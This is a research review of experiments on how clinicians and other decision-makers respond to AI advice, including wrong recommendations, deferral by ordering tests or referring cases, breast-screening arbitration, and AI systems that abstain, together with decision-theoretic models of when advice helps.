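Few clinical experiments combine wrong AI advice with a third option, such as ordering another test. Usually, clinicians can only follow the advice or override it. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, mostly nurses, had only these two options and followed half of the incorrect recommendations. Some might have preferred to order a test.

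Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, offered more options. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each resident saw correct estimates for some cases and estimates that were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points for others. Residents could recommend annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging or a biopsy. Annual screening amounts to rejecting the case, while follow-up and additional imaging defer it. A biopsy is also a test, but it was the strongest available response to a suspected cancer, so it is the closest to acceptance.

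Residents chose the right option in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of this difference came from the ten less experienced residents, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% for malignant cases. The ten advanced residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The published results give only the share of correct choices, so they don't show whether wrong advice led residents to reject these cancers or to defer them. This matters because additional imaging may delay a diagnosis briefly, while annual screening may delay it by a year. The study also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct estimates helping the residents, and wrong ones may have done less harm than it appears.

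Residents also placed each case on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still recommended what the estimate implied. This looks like a change of threshold, since the estimate seems to have changed their recommendation but not their judgement of the case. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe it as delegating responsibility to the AI. But the scoring combined the five categories into three groups, so a resident's belief could have shifted considerably and still been scored as correct.

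In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied how urgently doctors arrange tests. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble, then answered a question about what to do next. Before seeing any AI advice, 26% asked the patient to return in a week, 62% ordered a stress test within two to three days, and 12% sent the patient to the emergency department, the answer the researchers scored as correct. Nobody chose immediate catheterisation, an invasive heart procedure. After the physicians saw advice from GPT-4, their accuracy over four questions rose by 18 percentage points, and many of the gains were on this question.

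Nearly all the physicians had deferred from the start. The advice changed how soon the patient would be examined and by whom, which a count of deferrals would have missed. GPT-4 had an advantage because its written summary of the case mentioned an abnormality on the heart tracing that some physicians had overlooked in the image, although Goh and colleagues doubt that this affected the result.

The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice. But when the researchers repeated the prompt in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test instead. That advice would have confirmed most physicians' first answer, which the researchers scored as wrong.

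### Testing as a response to disagreement

Doctors also say they would order tests when an AI contradicts them. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 UK cardiologists what they would do in that situation. The most common answer was to investigate further. Others said they would consult a colleague or review the patient's records, and a few said they would do nothing more.

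The cardiologists also said how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% if they had diagnosed coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65% if the AI had diagnosed it and they had not. Read literally, these figures give an acceptance threshold of 69% and a rejection threshold of 35%, since being 65% confident that a patient has no disease leaves a 35% chance of it. It seems unlikely that cardiologists would do nothing more for a patient with that much risk. They were probably describing how sure they would have felt before hearing from the AI, or giving a rough sense of certainty instead of a probability.

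Ordering a test after every disagreement would noticeably raise costs. In a trial that Mahdavi and colleagues also analysed, the AI and the cardiologists disagreed about 113 of 854 patients, or 13%. The researchers estimate that if false positives rose by one percentage point across the UK's 61,000 annual stress scans, about 610 patients would have unnecessary investigations, costing £1.4 million in total.

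Doctors may respond more strongly to a warning than to reassurance. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to do a biopsy if an AI called an apparently benign lesion malignant. If the AI called a suspicious lesion benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to do one. This is reasonable when missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. The earlier table of predicted transitions has the same asymmetry, because a flag makes a test worthwhile at a belief of 3% but an unmarked film does not make one unnecessary at 50%.

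Patients may add to the pressure to test. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants chose between another CT in six months and an immediate PET-CT, a more extensive scan. When the radiologist rated the finding as less serious than the AI did, 48% of participants followed the radiologist's recommendation, compared with 63% to 65% in the other groups, one of which had no AI. A doctor who expects patients to object may order a test they consider unnecessary.

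Expecting AI advice can influence a doctor's decision about testing before the advice arrives. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a pathologist who thought a tiny area of tissue was probably benign but was considering an extra stain to check. The pathologist expected the AI to support the request by marking the area as suspicious, and the AI did mark it. The diagnosis changed to low-grade cancer. This is a single case, but it shows why a doctor's first judgement may not be independent of the AI if the doctor knows that advice is coming.

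### Partial agreement

Doctors can also agree with part of a recommendation, or agree with it on a condition. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 intensive care doctors to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor had AI information for three of the patients. For one patient, the AI recommended a second drug to raise blood pressure. Many doctors agreed that the patient might eventually need it, but wanted to delay it or see whether fluids worked first.

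Sivaraman and colleagues call this "adaptation." A study that recorded only the immediate decision would count it as overriding the advice, even though the doctor might give the drug later the same day. To classify it properly, researchers would have to ask what the doctor was waiting for and what result would change the plan.

Some doctors used a small dose of treatment as a test. One member of an intensive care team said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". When the AI showed that a patient was as likely as not to need blood pressure drugs, another doctor proposed giving a little fluid quickly and watching the response. Giving a small dose is partly acceptance and partly deferral. In the model, it reduces the loss from deferring when the patient is sick, because the patient gets some treatment immediately. If that loss fell from 5 to 1 in the earlier example, the acceptance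 threshold would rise from 75% to 94%, so the doctor should delay full treatment for more patients.

AI information sometimes made doctors readier to choose a treatment instead. When it showed little difference in outcomes between the treatments, or no consensus among earlier doctors, some chose one without ordering another test. This also fits the model if the treatments are equally good for the patient, because a test then has no value. But similar average outcomes among past patients don't guarantee this. If one treatment suits half of them and the other suits the rest, a test that shows which group a patient belongs to could be very valuable.

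## Passing a case to a second person

Instead of ordering a test, a person can defer by handing the case to somebody else. In 2023, *Confirmation trees* introduced the hybrid confirmation tree, which makes this a fixed rule. One person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

An organisation that uses the tree follows a three-way rule. It accepts a case after two "yes" answers, rejects it after two "no" answers and defers it after a disagreement. Suppose half of all cases are "yes" cases, the first person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table gives the probability that a case is a "yes" case, given both answers.

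| | AI answers "yes" | AI answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First person answers "yes" | 96% (accept) | 41% (defer) |
| First person answers "no" | 59% (defer) | 4% (reject) |

A doctor with the earlier thresholds of 5% and 75% would make the same choices. But the tree doesn't account for how common "yes" cases are. If only one patient in 100 has the disease, the probability of disease is 19% after two "yes" answers and at most 1.4% after a disagreement. The same doctor should then defer after two "yes" answers and reject after a disagreement.

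### How accurate the second person must be

The next table shows how 100 cases move through the tree. In the second column, the first person and the AI are as accurate as before, but they are wrong together on ten cases instead of three.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 10 |
| Only the first person right | 12 | 5 |
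| Cases sent to the second person | 29 | 15 |
| Right after the second person decides | 91.2 | 87 |

With independent errors, the tree does slightly better than a majority vote of three such people, which would be right 89.6% of the time. It also needs an average of 1.29 people per case, compared with 2.32 for the vote if the third person is called only to break ties. Shared errors reduce the number of referrals but lower accuracy, because nobody reviews a case on which the first person and the AI agree. Even a perfect second person could not raise accuracy above 90% in the second column.

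Both totals assume that the second person is still right 80% of the time on disputed cases, which may well be harder than average. On agreed cases, the tree gives the same answer as the AI alone, so the tree beats the AI only if the second person is right more often than the AI on disputed cases. That requires accuracy above 59% (17 out of 29) with independent errors and above 67% (10 out of 15) with shared errors.

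In the same figures, 29 referrals prevent 6.2 errors in the first column compared with using the AI's answers alone, and 15 referrals prevent two errors in the second. If all errors are equally bad, a referral is worthwhile when its burden is less than 21% of the harm of an error in the first column, or 13% in the second.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* applied the rule to six existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and geopolitical forecasting. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. However, the AI alone was more accurate than the rule on all six datasets, which the paper attributes to people and AI tending to make the same mistakes.

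### Comparison with AI advice

An organisation may still need a person to approve each decision, for legal or ethical reasons. Usually, one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. *Beyond AI advice* compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets of more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

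| Task | Gain from the tree (points) | 95% interval | Cases sent to a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (109 dermatologists) | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| News headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
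| Colonoscopy (experts) | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy (non-experts) | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree did better in all ten comparisons, though four of the intervals include zero. The simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The overall figure is probably higher because rearrest predictions, where the gain was large, make up more than 60% of the cases.

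The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person was wrong, and in about 13 the first person was right and the AI was wrong. People who saw advice that contradicted them mostly kept their own answer, following correct advice 34% of the time and overriding wrong advice 80% of the time. That gives 17 or 18 correct decisions in the 34 disputed cases. The second person in the tree chose the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, which gives about 21 correct decisions in the same 34 cases.

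*Beyond AI advice* explains this with signal detection theory, treating right advice as a signal that people must pick out from wrong advice. People's sensitivity (how well they tell the two apart) was too low, and their criterion (how convincing advice must be before they follow it) was too strict. Which problem mattered more depended on the task. For the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so following the AI more often would have closed the gap. For the book reviews, both were right more than 80% of the time, and only getting much better at telling right advice from wrong would have helped. Explaining the AI's answer did not reliably solve the problem. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice and less accurate in three, all on hotel reviews.

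These averages also cast doubt on the 80% assumption. They imply that people working alone were right about 69% of the time on all cases, but only about 62% as the second person on disputed ones. Someone who always followed the AI would also have got about 21 of the 34 disputed cases right, without a second person. If the second person's rates of 71% and 47% applied to the earlier example with shared errors, the tree would be right 84.5% of the time, just below the AI's 85%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the people in that example are more accurate than those in the datasets.

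An organisation can get better results by choosing an accurate second person. When the second person was among the most accurate third of participants, the tree beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. When the second person was among the least accurate third, the tree did slightly worse than AI advice.

In this comparison, the researchers paired answers that people had already given instead of running the tree live, so the second person did not know that the case was in dispute. They also had to turn every answer into a "yes" or a "no". In the colonoscopy data, doctors could answer "uncertain", and the analysis scored this the same as a wrong diagnosis, even when deferring was sensible.

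### Disputed mammograms

Breast screening provides evidence from people who knew they were settling a dispute. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, in which further readers decide. Others send every proposed recall, even when both readers agree. Few women screened have cancer, so this second policy makes sense for the same reason as deferring after two "yes" answers in the rare-disease example.

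Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers arbitrated the disputed cases as they would at work. The share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that arbitrates every recall.

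After arbitration, the results with AI were about as good as those with two human readers. The process with AI identified 49.2% of the cancers that were found within 39 months, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%.

The arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, overruling 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of healthy women (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer. Routine screening had missed most of these cancers, which were found later through symptoms or at the next screening. The published percentages imply that the first reader or the AI flagged 124 such cancers, and that only 31 were still marked for recall after arbitration. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's apparent ability to find cancers earlier.

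Not all of the arbitrators' decisions were clear mistakes. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the location of the cancer was known, the AI had marked only the wrong place. The arbitrators could also often see earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. An unchanged image may have reassured them, sometimes wrongly.

De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied referrals in a working screening service in Aberdeen. If routine reading had cleared a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, human readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 of 10,889 women this way, recalled 55 and found 11 more cancers. Most reviews took no more than 30 seconds, but it took about 122 of them to find each additional cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers the reviewers missed among the 1,290 women they did not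 recall, because the three-year follow-up is incomplete.

The number of human readings also depends on how many people settle each dispute. De Vries and colleagues estimated the effect of adding these extra reviews while using AI as the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed not to recall. Human readings would fall by 31% if one person decided each extra review, and by 19% if three people did.

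Total work can also fall sharply while more of it shifts to senior staff. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader reduced ordinary readings by 46.4% but raised arbitration readings by 60.3%. If an arbitration reading takes five times as long as an ordinary one, as the study assumes, total reading time falls by 32%, but arbitration's share of that time rises from 13% to 32%. Some services do not let radiographers arbitrate. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on past cases may underestimate the extra arbitration.

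### When reviewers are busy

The calculations so far keep the second person's accuracy fixed, however many cases arrive. If a heavier workload reduced their accuracy on disputed cases from 80% to 70%, the tree in the earlier example would be right 88.3% of the time with independent errors and 85.5% with shared errors. The second figure is only 0.5 percentage points above the AI's 85%, so the referrals would lose nearly all their benefit.

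Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, built this effect into a model. A machine examines a batch of cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to a human operator, whose accuracy falls as the number of referrals rises. (The machine makes the referral here, so this is not a person's deferral, but a busy reviewer raises the cost in the same way.) Each case has a referral index:

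referral index = expected loss if the machine decides − expected loss if the operator decides

The operator's expected loss includes a fixed penalty for the referral and depends on the workload. Kaza and colleagues prove that, for any number of referrals, the machine should refer the cases with the highest indices. The machine then compares the total expected loss for every possible number of referrals and picks the number with the lowest loss.

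In one of their illustrations, the penalty is 12 for missing a "yes" case, 8 for a false alarm and 0.5 for each referral. Suppose the operator is right 90% of the time when handling few cases and 70% when handling many.

| Machine's probability of "yes" | Loss if the machine decides | Loss with an operator who has few cases | Loss with a busy operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
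| 15% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The machine should refer the 40% case however many cases the operator has, but the 15% case only if the operator has few others. A referral also affects the cases already waiting. If the operator has ten cases like the one in the first row, and an eleventh reduces accuracy by one percentage point, the expected loss on the first ten rises by 0.96 in total, nearly twice the fixed charge of 0.5. An organisation that counts only the operator's time on each new case will therefore refer too many cases.

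Kaza and colleagues tested their policy with people who classified objects on a simulated radar screen under time pressure. The policy performed significantly better than one that chose referrals without using the machine's data on each case. Both policies took the operator's workload into account, so the result supports choosing cases by their index but doesn't show how much allowing for workload helps.

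### Asking for a second opinion

People can also consult a colleague and keep the decision themselves. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI advised them on every review and was right on 15.

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another worker's answer each time. They followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the other worker usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times out of four, these changes roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly.

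In the second experiment, with 516 participants, the same second opinions were attributed either to a worker or to another AI. The stated source made no significant difference, but the more often the second opinions disagreed with the AI, the less participants followed its advice.

In the third experiment, the 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Only 34.0% of one group and 38.8% of the other ever did. Those who did asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% and 43% of the time) than when it was right (47% and 37%), but the difference could be due to chance.

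Asking did seem to help the 31 people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI. Over-reliance in this group was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. But these people chose to ask, so they may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure.

None of these studies measures voluntary escalation, in which the first person chooses to give up the decision. In the tree and in breast screening, fixed rules determined which cases were passed on. In the radar experiment a machine passed them on, and Lu and colleagues' participants always had to decide for themselves. Lu and colleagues mention content moderators who could consult a colleague, but they did not study any. The results so far cannot show how often a content moderator or loan officer would escalate a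 case after seeing AI advice.

The two-threshold model predicts when people should pass a case to a second person. Suppose both errors are equally bad and a colleague is right 85% of the time on cases of this kind. A person who is 70% sure of an answer should hand the case over if doing so is less than 15% as bad as an error. If AI advice raised that person's confidence to 90%, they should keep the case. An experiment could test this by offering a hand-over at a stated price and recording people's confidence before and after the advice. If the advice were sometimes wrong, the experiment would also show whether false confidence stops people from handing over the cases that most need a second person.

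## When the AI withholds its advice

Some AI systems give a recommendation only on certain cases. On the others, the person usually knows that the AI examined the case and abstained, which can itself be informative. If software abstains mainly on blurred X-rays, for instance, an abstention suggests that the X-ray is hard to read, and the doctor should be less sure of their own reading too.

An abstention is evidence for or against disease only if the software abstains at different rates on sick and healthy patients. Even if the rates are equal, an abstention can change how strong the doctor's own reading is as evidence. Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% chance of disease for each of two patients before looking at their films. One film looks clear, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, and the other looks fairly clear, with a ratio of 4/9. On films that are hard to read, these ratios weaken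 to 1/3 and 2/3. The table shows the doctor's belief and best action with the earlier thresholds of 5% and 75%.

| How the doctor interprets the abstention | Clear film | Fairly clear film |
|---|---|---|
| It means nothing | 2.7% (reject) | 10% (defer) |
| The film is hard to read | 7.7% (defer) | 14% (defer) |
| It is the same as an unmarked film | 0.3% (reject) | 1.2% (reject) |

In the last row, the doctor mistakenly treats the abstention as a "no" from software that is right 90% of the time, and sends home a patient who needs a scan. Abstention can therefore make deferral more or less common, depending on how people interpret it.

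### Two early experiments

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested engineers' usual assumption that people decide the same way whether or not they know that an AI has abstained. They asked 198 online participants to look for animals in 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had abstained on all 80, but participants did not know that it had abstained on every one. With each photograph, they saw no message, a statement that the AI had abstained, the AI's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction.

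Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they knew only that the AI had abstained. Seeing the prediction made them less accurate on average. Compared with no message, a correct prediction shown alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. The researchers picked photographs on which the AI was wrong half the time, so these averages would differ in normal use. Bondi and colleagues did not record how long people took, but their guess is that participants took the abstention to mean that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder.

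*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) studied what people think of software that abstains. In the experiment, 108 people read 30 short descriptions by shoppers and judged whether each shopper wanted a laptop or a jacket. Ten descriptions were ambiguous. For these, the software gave one group correct suggestions, gave another group wrong ones, and abstained for the third. Participants correctly labelled 76% of the ambiguous descriptions when the suggestions were correct, 69% when the software abstained and 42% when the suggestions were wrong.

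The three groups rated the software's performance, competence and trustworthiness about equally, so abstaining did not noticeably lower people's opinion of it. But even the group that received wrong suggestions rated its performance 5.75 out of 7, which suggests that the ratings mostly reflect the 20 easy descriptions, where the software was always right. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small difference.

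To find ambiguous descriptions, Papenmeier and colleagues first asked 30 other people to label them, with "don't know / unsure" as a third option. For one description, 63% chose that option. The main results give only the share of correct labels, so they do not show whether people are more willing to say they don't know when the AI abstains.

### Missed treatments after an abstention

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that when an AI abstains, this can change which mistakes people make. In the study, 259 US clinicians were asked to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have more than one. An AI scored each cause separately, so it could abstain on one and still show its scores for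 the others.

Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's scores. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message leaving the decision to the clinician. The table covers only the causes that the AI mostly got wrong.

| | No AI | AI scores shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
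| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians had to acknowledge that an abstention did not mean the AI had ruled out the condition before they could continue. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still read it that way, which is the mistake in the last row of the first table. Another possibility is that the displayed scores made the other causes come to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated how likely each cause was, and their diagnostic errors followed a similar pattern, so their beliefs probably changed, not only their willingness to treat.

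The survey offered treatments but no further tests. A clinician who wanted another test before starting antibiotics could only leave the antibiotics unselected, which counted as a missed treatment if the patient had pneumonia. Some of the rise in missed treatments may therefore come from clinicians postponing the decision. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI).

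The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing caution could also explain part of the rise. A group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether they did. In another exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

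### Following later advice

In a preregistered experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues asked whether an AI's abstentions make people more or less likely to follow the advice it does give. They recruited 600 US adults online and analysed data from 455. Under rules set in advance, they excluded people who failed a bot check, an attention check or a question about how the AI worked.

Participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

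In a study by Wolczynski and colleagues, the AI abstained for 242 participants on two decisions, picked at random from the third to the sixth. The other 213 participants always got advice. On two of those four decisions, the AI recommended a good option they had not chosen, even if their own choice was also good. On the last two decisions, the AI did this for everyone, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to the recommended option. Both groups got only good advice, so better advice cannot explain a difference in how often they switched.

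*Preregistered results.* The researchers predicted that the effect of abstention would depend on how expert people considered themselves. Participants rated their financial skill on three questions, and the analysis treated the top 30% (115 people) as experts, though they were not finance professionals. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how mentally taxing it was to deal with the AI's advice, for example whether it was hard to judge when to rely on it.

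| | Always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who followed the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who followed the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Burden on self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Burden on others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The effect of abstention on following advice differed significantly between self-rated experts and others (p = 0.016), by about 19 percentage points after adjusting for other factors. The difference remained significant when the analysis used the full range of self-ratings instead of a cut-off (p = 0.032). The 5-point fall among the others was not significant by itself. Actual accuracy did not predict who responded well to abstention, so the response seems to have depended on how expert people felt.

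Abstention also reduced the burden significantly more for experts than for others (p = 0.024), and people who reported a lower burden followed advice more often. From these two links, Wolczynski and colleagues estimated that the lower burden accounted for 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.2) of the total rise of about 15 points among experts.

They conclude that burden accounts for the effect, partly because abstention had almost no remaining effect on whether participants followed advice once their model included burden. But they estimated a single remaining effect for experts and others together. The rise among 115 experts and the fall among 340 others cancel out almost exactly, so the estimate would be close to zero whatever the role of burden. Participants also rated the burden after the last decision, and people who had just followed the advice may have remembered it as less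 demanding. Burden probably explains part of the rise, but the data leave most of it unexplained.

In an exploratory analysis of experts whose first choice was poor, 61% of those in the abstention group followed advice before the first abstention, and 67% did so afterwards. In the group that always got advice, the rate fell from 57% to 41%. Abstention therefore seems to have prevented a decline more than it raised experts' interest in advice, though this analysis covers only 182 decisions. In another exploratory result, experts in the abstention group made good final choices more often on the last two decisions (87%, compared with 78%).

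These gains followed a loss on the third to sixth decisions, when 83% of final choices in the abstention group were good, compared with 91% in the other group. The loss occurred because the AI had withheld good advice at random. A real system would abstain mainly where its advice was poor, so the loss should be smaller.

The two groups also differed in how often the AI disagreed with participants. After six decisions, it had disagreed about three times on average in the group that always got advice, and only once in the abstention group. Experts may have tired of being contradicted. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who met more disagreement later followed less advice, but they could check this in only 55 people.

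The instructions probably influenced how participants interpreted an abstention. They described the AI as giving advice only when it would be highly valuable, so a participant could reasonably conclude from "No advice available" that their choice was already fine. The response times fit this interpretation. On the third to sixth decisions, participants spent an average of 23 seconds on their final choice in the abstention group and 43 seconds in the other group. If the abstention group also averaged 43 seconds when they had advice, they spent only about 3 seconds when they had none. They had less to weigh without advice, but they do not seem to have reconsidered their choice.

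### Choosing when to advise

Designers can choose which cases an AI advises on. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a policy on 6,250 earlier predictions about whether defendants would break the terms of their release. The policy compares a person's first prediction with an algorithm's, and shows the algorithm's prediction only when that prediction is likely to be more accurate. In an experiment with 1,096 people, the policy gave advice on 37% of predictions. The researchers scored each prediction as one minus its squared error.

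| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 |

The policy improved on constant advice, but by much less than perfect timing would have. If a predicted risk above 30% counts as high, people using the policy missed more of the defendants who broke their terms than people given constant advice did (51% compared with 42%), but raised fewer false alarms (23% compared with 38%).

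Noti and Chen also found that random advice was followed more closely by people who received it less often, which they call a scarcity effect. The self-rated experts in the finance experiment behaved similarly, but the other participants did not. When the policy withheld advice, the person's first prediction automatically became final, so the experiment could not show how people respond when advice is withheld on the case they are deciding.

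Being more accurate is not enough if the person will ignore the advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, therefore include an estimate of how likely the person is to follow it, based on the person's confidence and the AI's. Let q be this probability, L_P the expected loss from the person's first answer, L_A the expected loss from the AI's answer, and c the cost of the time and effort the person spends on a disagreement. The expected loss if the AI advises is

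q·L_A + (1 − q)·L_P + c.

If it abstains, the person's first answer stands and the expected loss is L_P. The AI should therefore advise only if

q(L_P − L_A) > c.

The AI should advise only if the chance that the person follows the advice, multiplied by the improvement if they do, exceeds c, the penalty for making them consider it. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, c is 0.1, and the AI, which is 80% likely to be right, disagrees with a doctor on a yes-or-no question. The improvement is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the doctor follows such advice half the time, the expected gain is 0.3, so the AI should advise. At one time in ten, the gain falls to 0.06 and the AI should abstain.

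*The Value of AI Advice* tests this rule with simulated people on data about heart disease, loans and staff departures. An AI that always advised often made these people worse off, even when it was more accurate than they were. An AI using the rule generally helped or did no harm. In one test, missing heart disease was three times as bad as a false alarm and c was zero. The rule reduced the average loss by 0.122 per patient, compared with 0.002 for constant advice. It led to fewer missed cases but more false alarms, and total errors rose by 18%.

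In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to linked decisions, such as those a driver makes on one journey. They attach a fixed penalty to each piece of advice and prove that the best policy advises only where doing so improves the expected result by at least the penalty, compared with giving no advice from then on. Such a policy rarely advises an excellent driver, who doesn't need advice, or a driver who almost never follows it.

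The simulated gains depend on people keeping their first answer after an abstention. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments when the AI abstained. An abstention under these rules is also ambiguous. It can mean that the AI agrees, that its answer is no better than the person's, or that it disagrees but the person would probably not listen. A doctor who mistook that disagreement for agreement would become more confident when they should have doubts.

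### Measuring deferral after an abstention

These studies measured whether people followed advice, how accurate they were and what they thought of the software. None reports how often people themselves defer when the AI abstains.

The omission also affects the rules for when to advise. A person who will not follow advice may still defer because of it. If s is the probability that advice leads the person to defer, and D is the expected loss from deferring, the rule becomes

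q(L_P − L_A) + s(L_P − D) > c.

Suppose a doctor is about to send home a patient who, according to the software, has a 30% chance of disease. With the earlier losses, the expected loss is 30 for sending the patient home, 14 for treating and 5 for a perfect scan. If the doctor has a 5% chance of responding to a flag by treating immediately, the gain under the original rule is 0.8. If c is 1, the gain is less than c, so the software should abstain. But if the flag also has a 40% chance of making the doctor order a scan, the gain is 10.8. Such a response is plausible, because in the X-ray survey physicians who had first ruled out a pneumothorax ordered a CT after 59% of flags. A rule that ignores deferral can therefore withhold warnings whose gain is much larger than c.

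The missing measurement is how often people defer after the AI abstains, compared with how often people without AI defer on the same cases. An experiment could ask participants to accept, reject or defer each case, with a stated penalty for deferring, and to say how likely they think it is that the answer is "yes". The AI would then advise or abstain, and participants would choose again. A group without AI would also choose twice, to show how much people change their minds just from a second look.

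Participants' beliefs would show how they interpreted the abstention. If they took it as a sign that the case was hard, confident beliefs should become less extreme and deferrals should rise. If they took it as a "no", beliefs should fall and rejections should rise. If they took it as approval of their first answer, they should become surer of that answer and defer less. The researchers could also tell one group that the AI abstains when it is unsure, and another that it does so when advice would not help. If deferrals rose only in the first group, the stated reason for abstaining would matter as much as the abstention itself.

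## Fitting and testing three-way models on people's choices

If doctors order more scans after an AI flags an X-ray, the flag may have changed their beliefs, their thresholds or how carefully they look at the film. Signal detection theory is one way to separate these explanations. It treats the evidence in each case as a single number, x, which tends to be higher in yes cases than in no cases. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can sort every case correctly. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average x in yes cases and the average x in no cases, measured in standard deviations. A criterion is the value of x at which a person's response changes.

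A yes-or-no task has one criterion, and a third option adds a second. The person accepts the case if x is above the upper criterion, rejects it if x is below the lower one, and defers if x is between them. Forensic examiners have given such three-way answers in large accuracy tests. They had no AI advice, but their answers show how to fit the model and what can go wrong.

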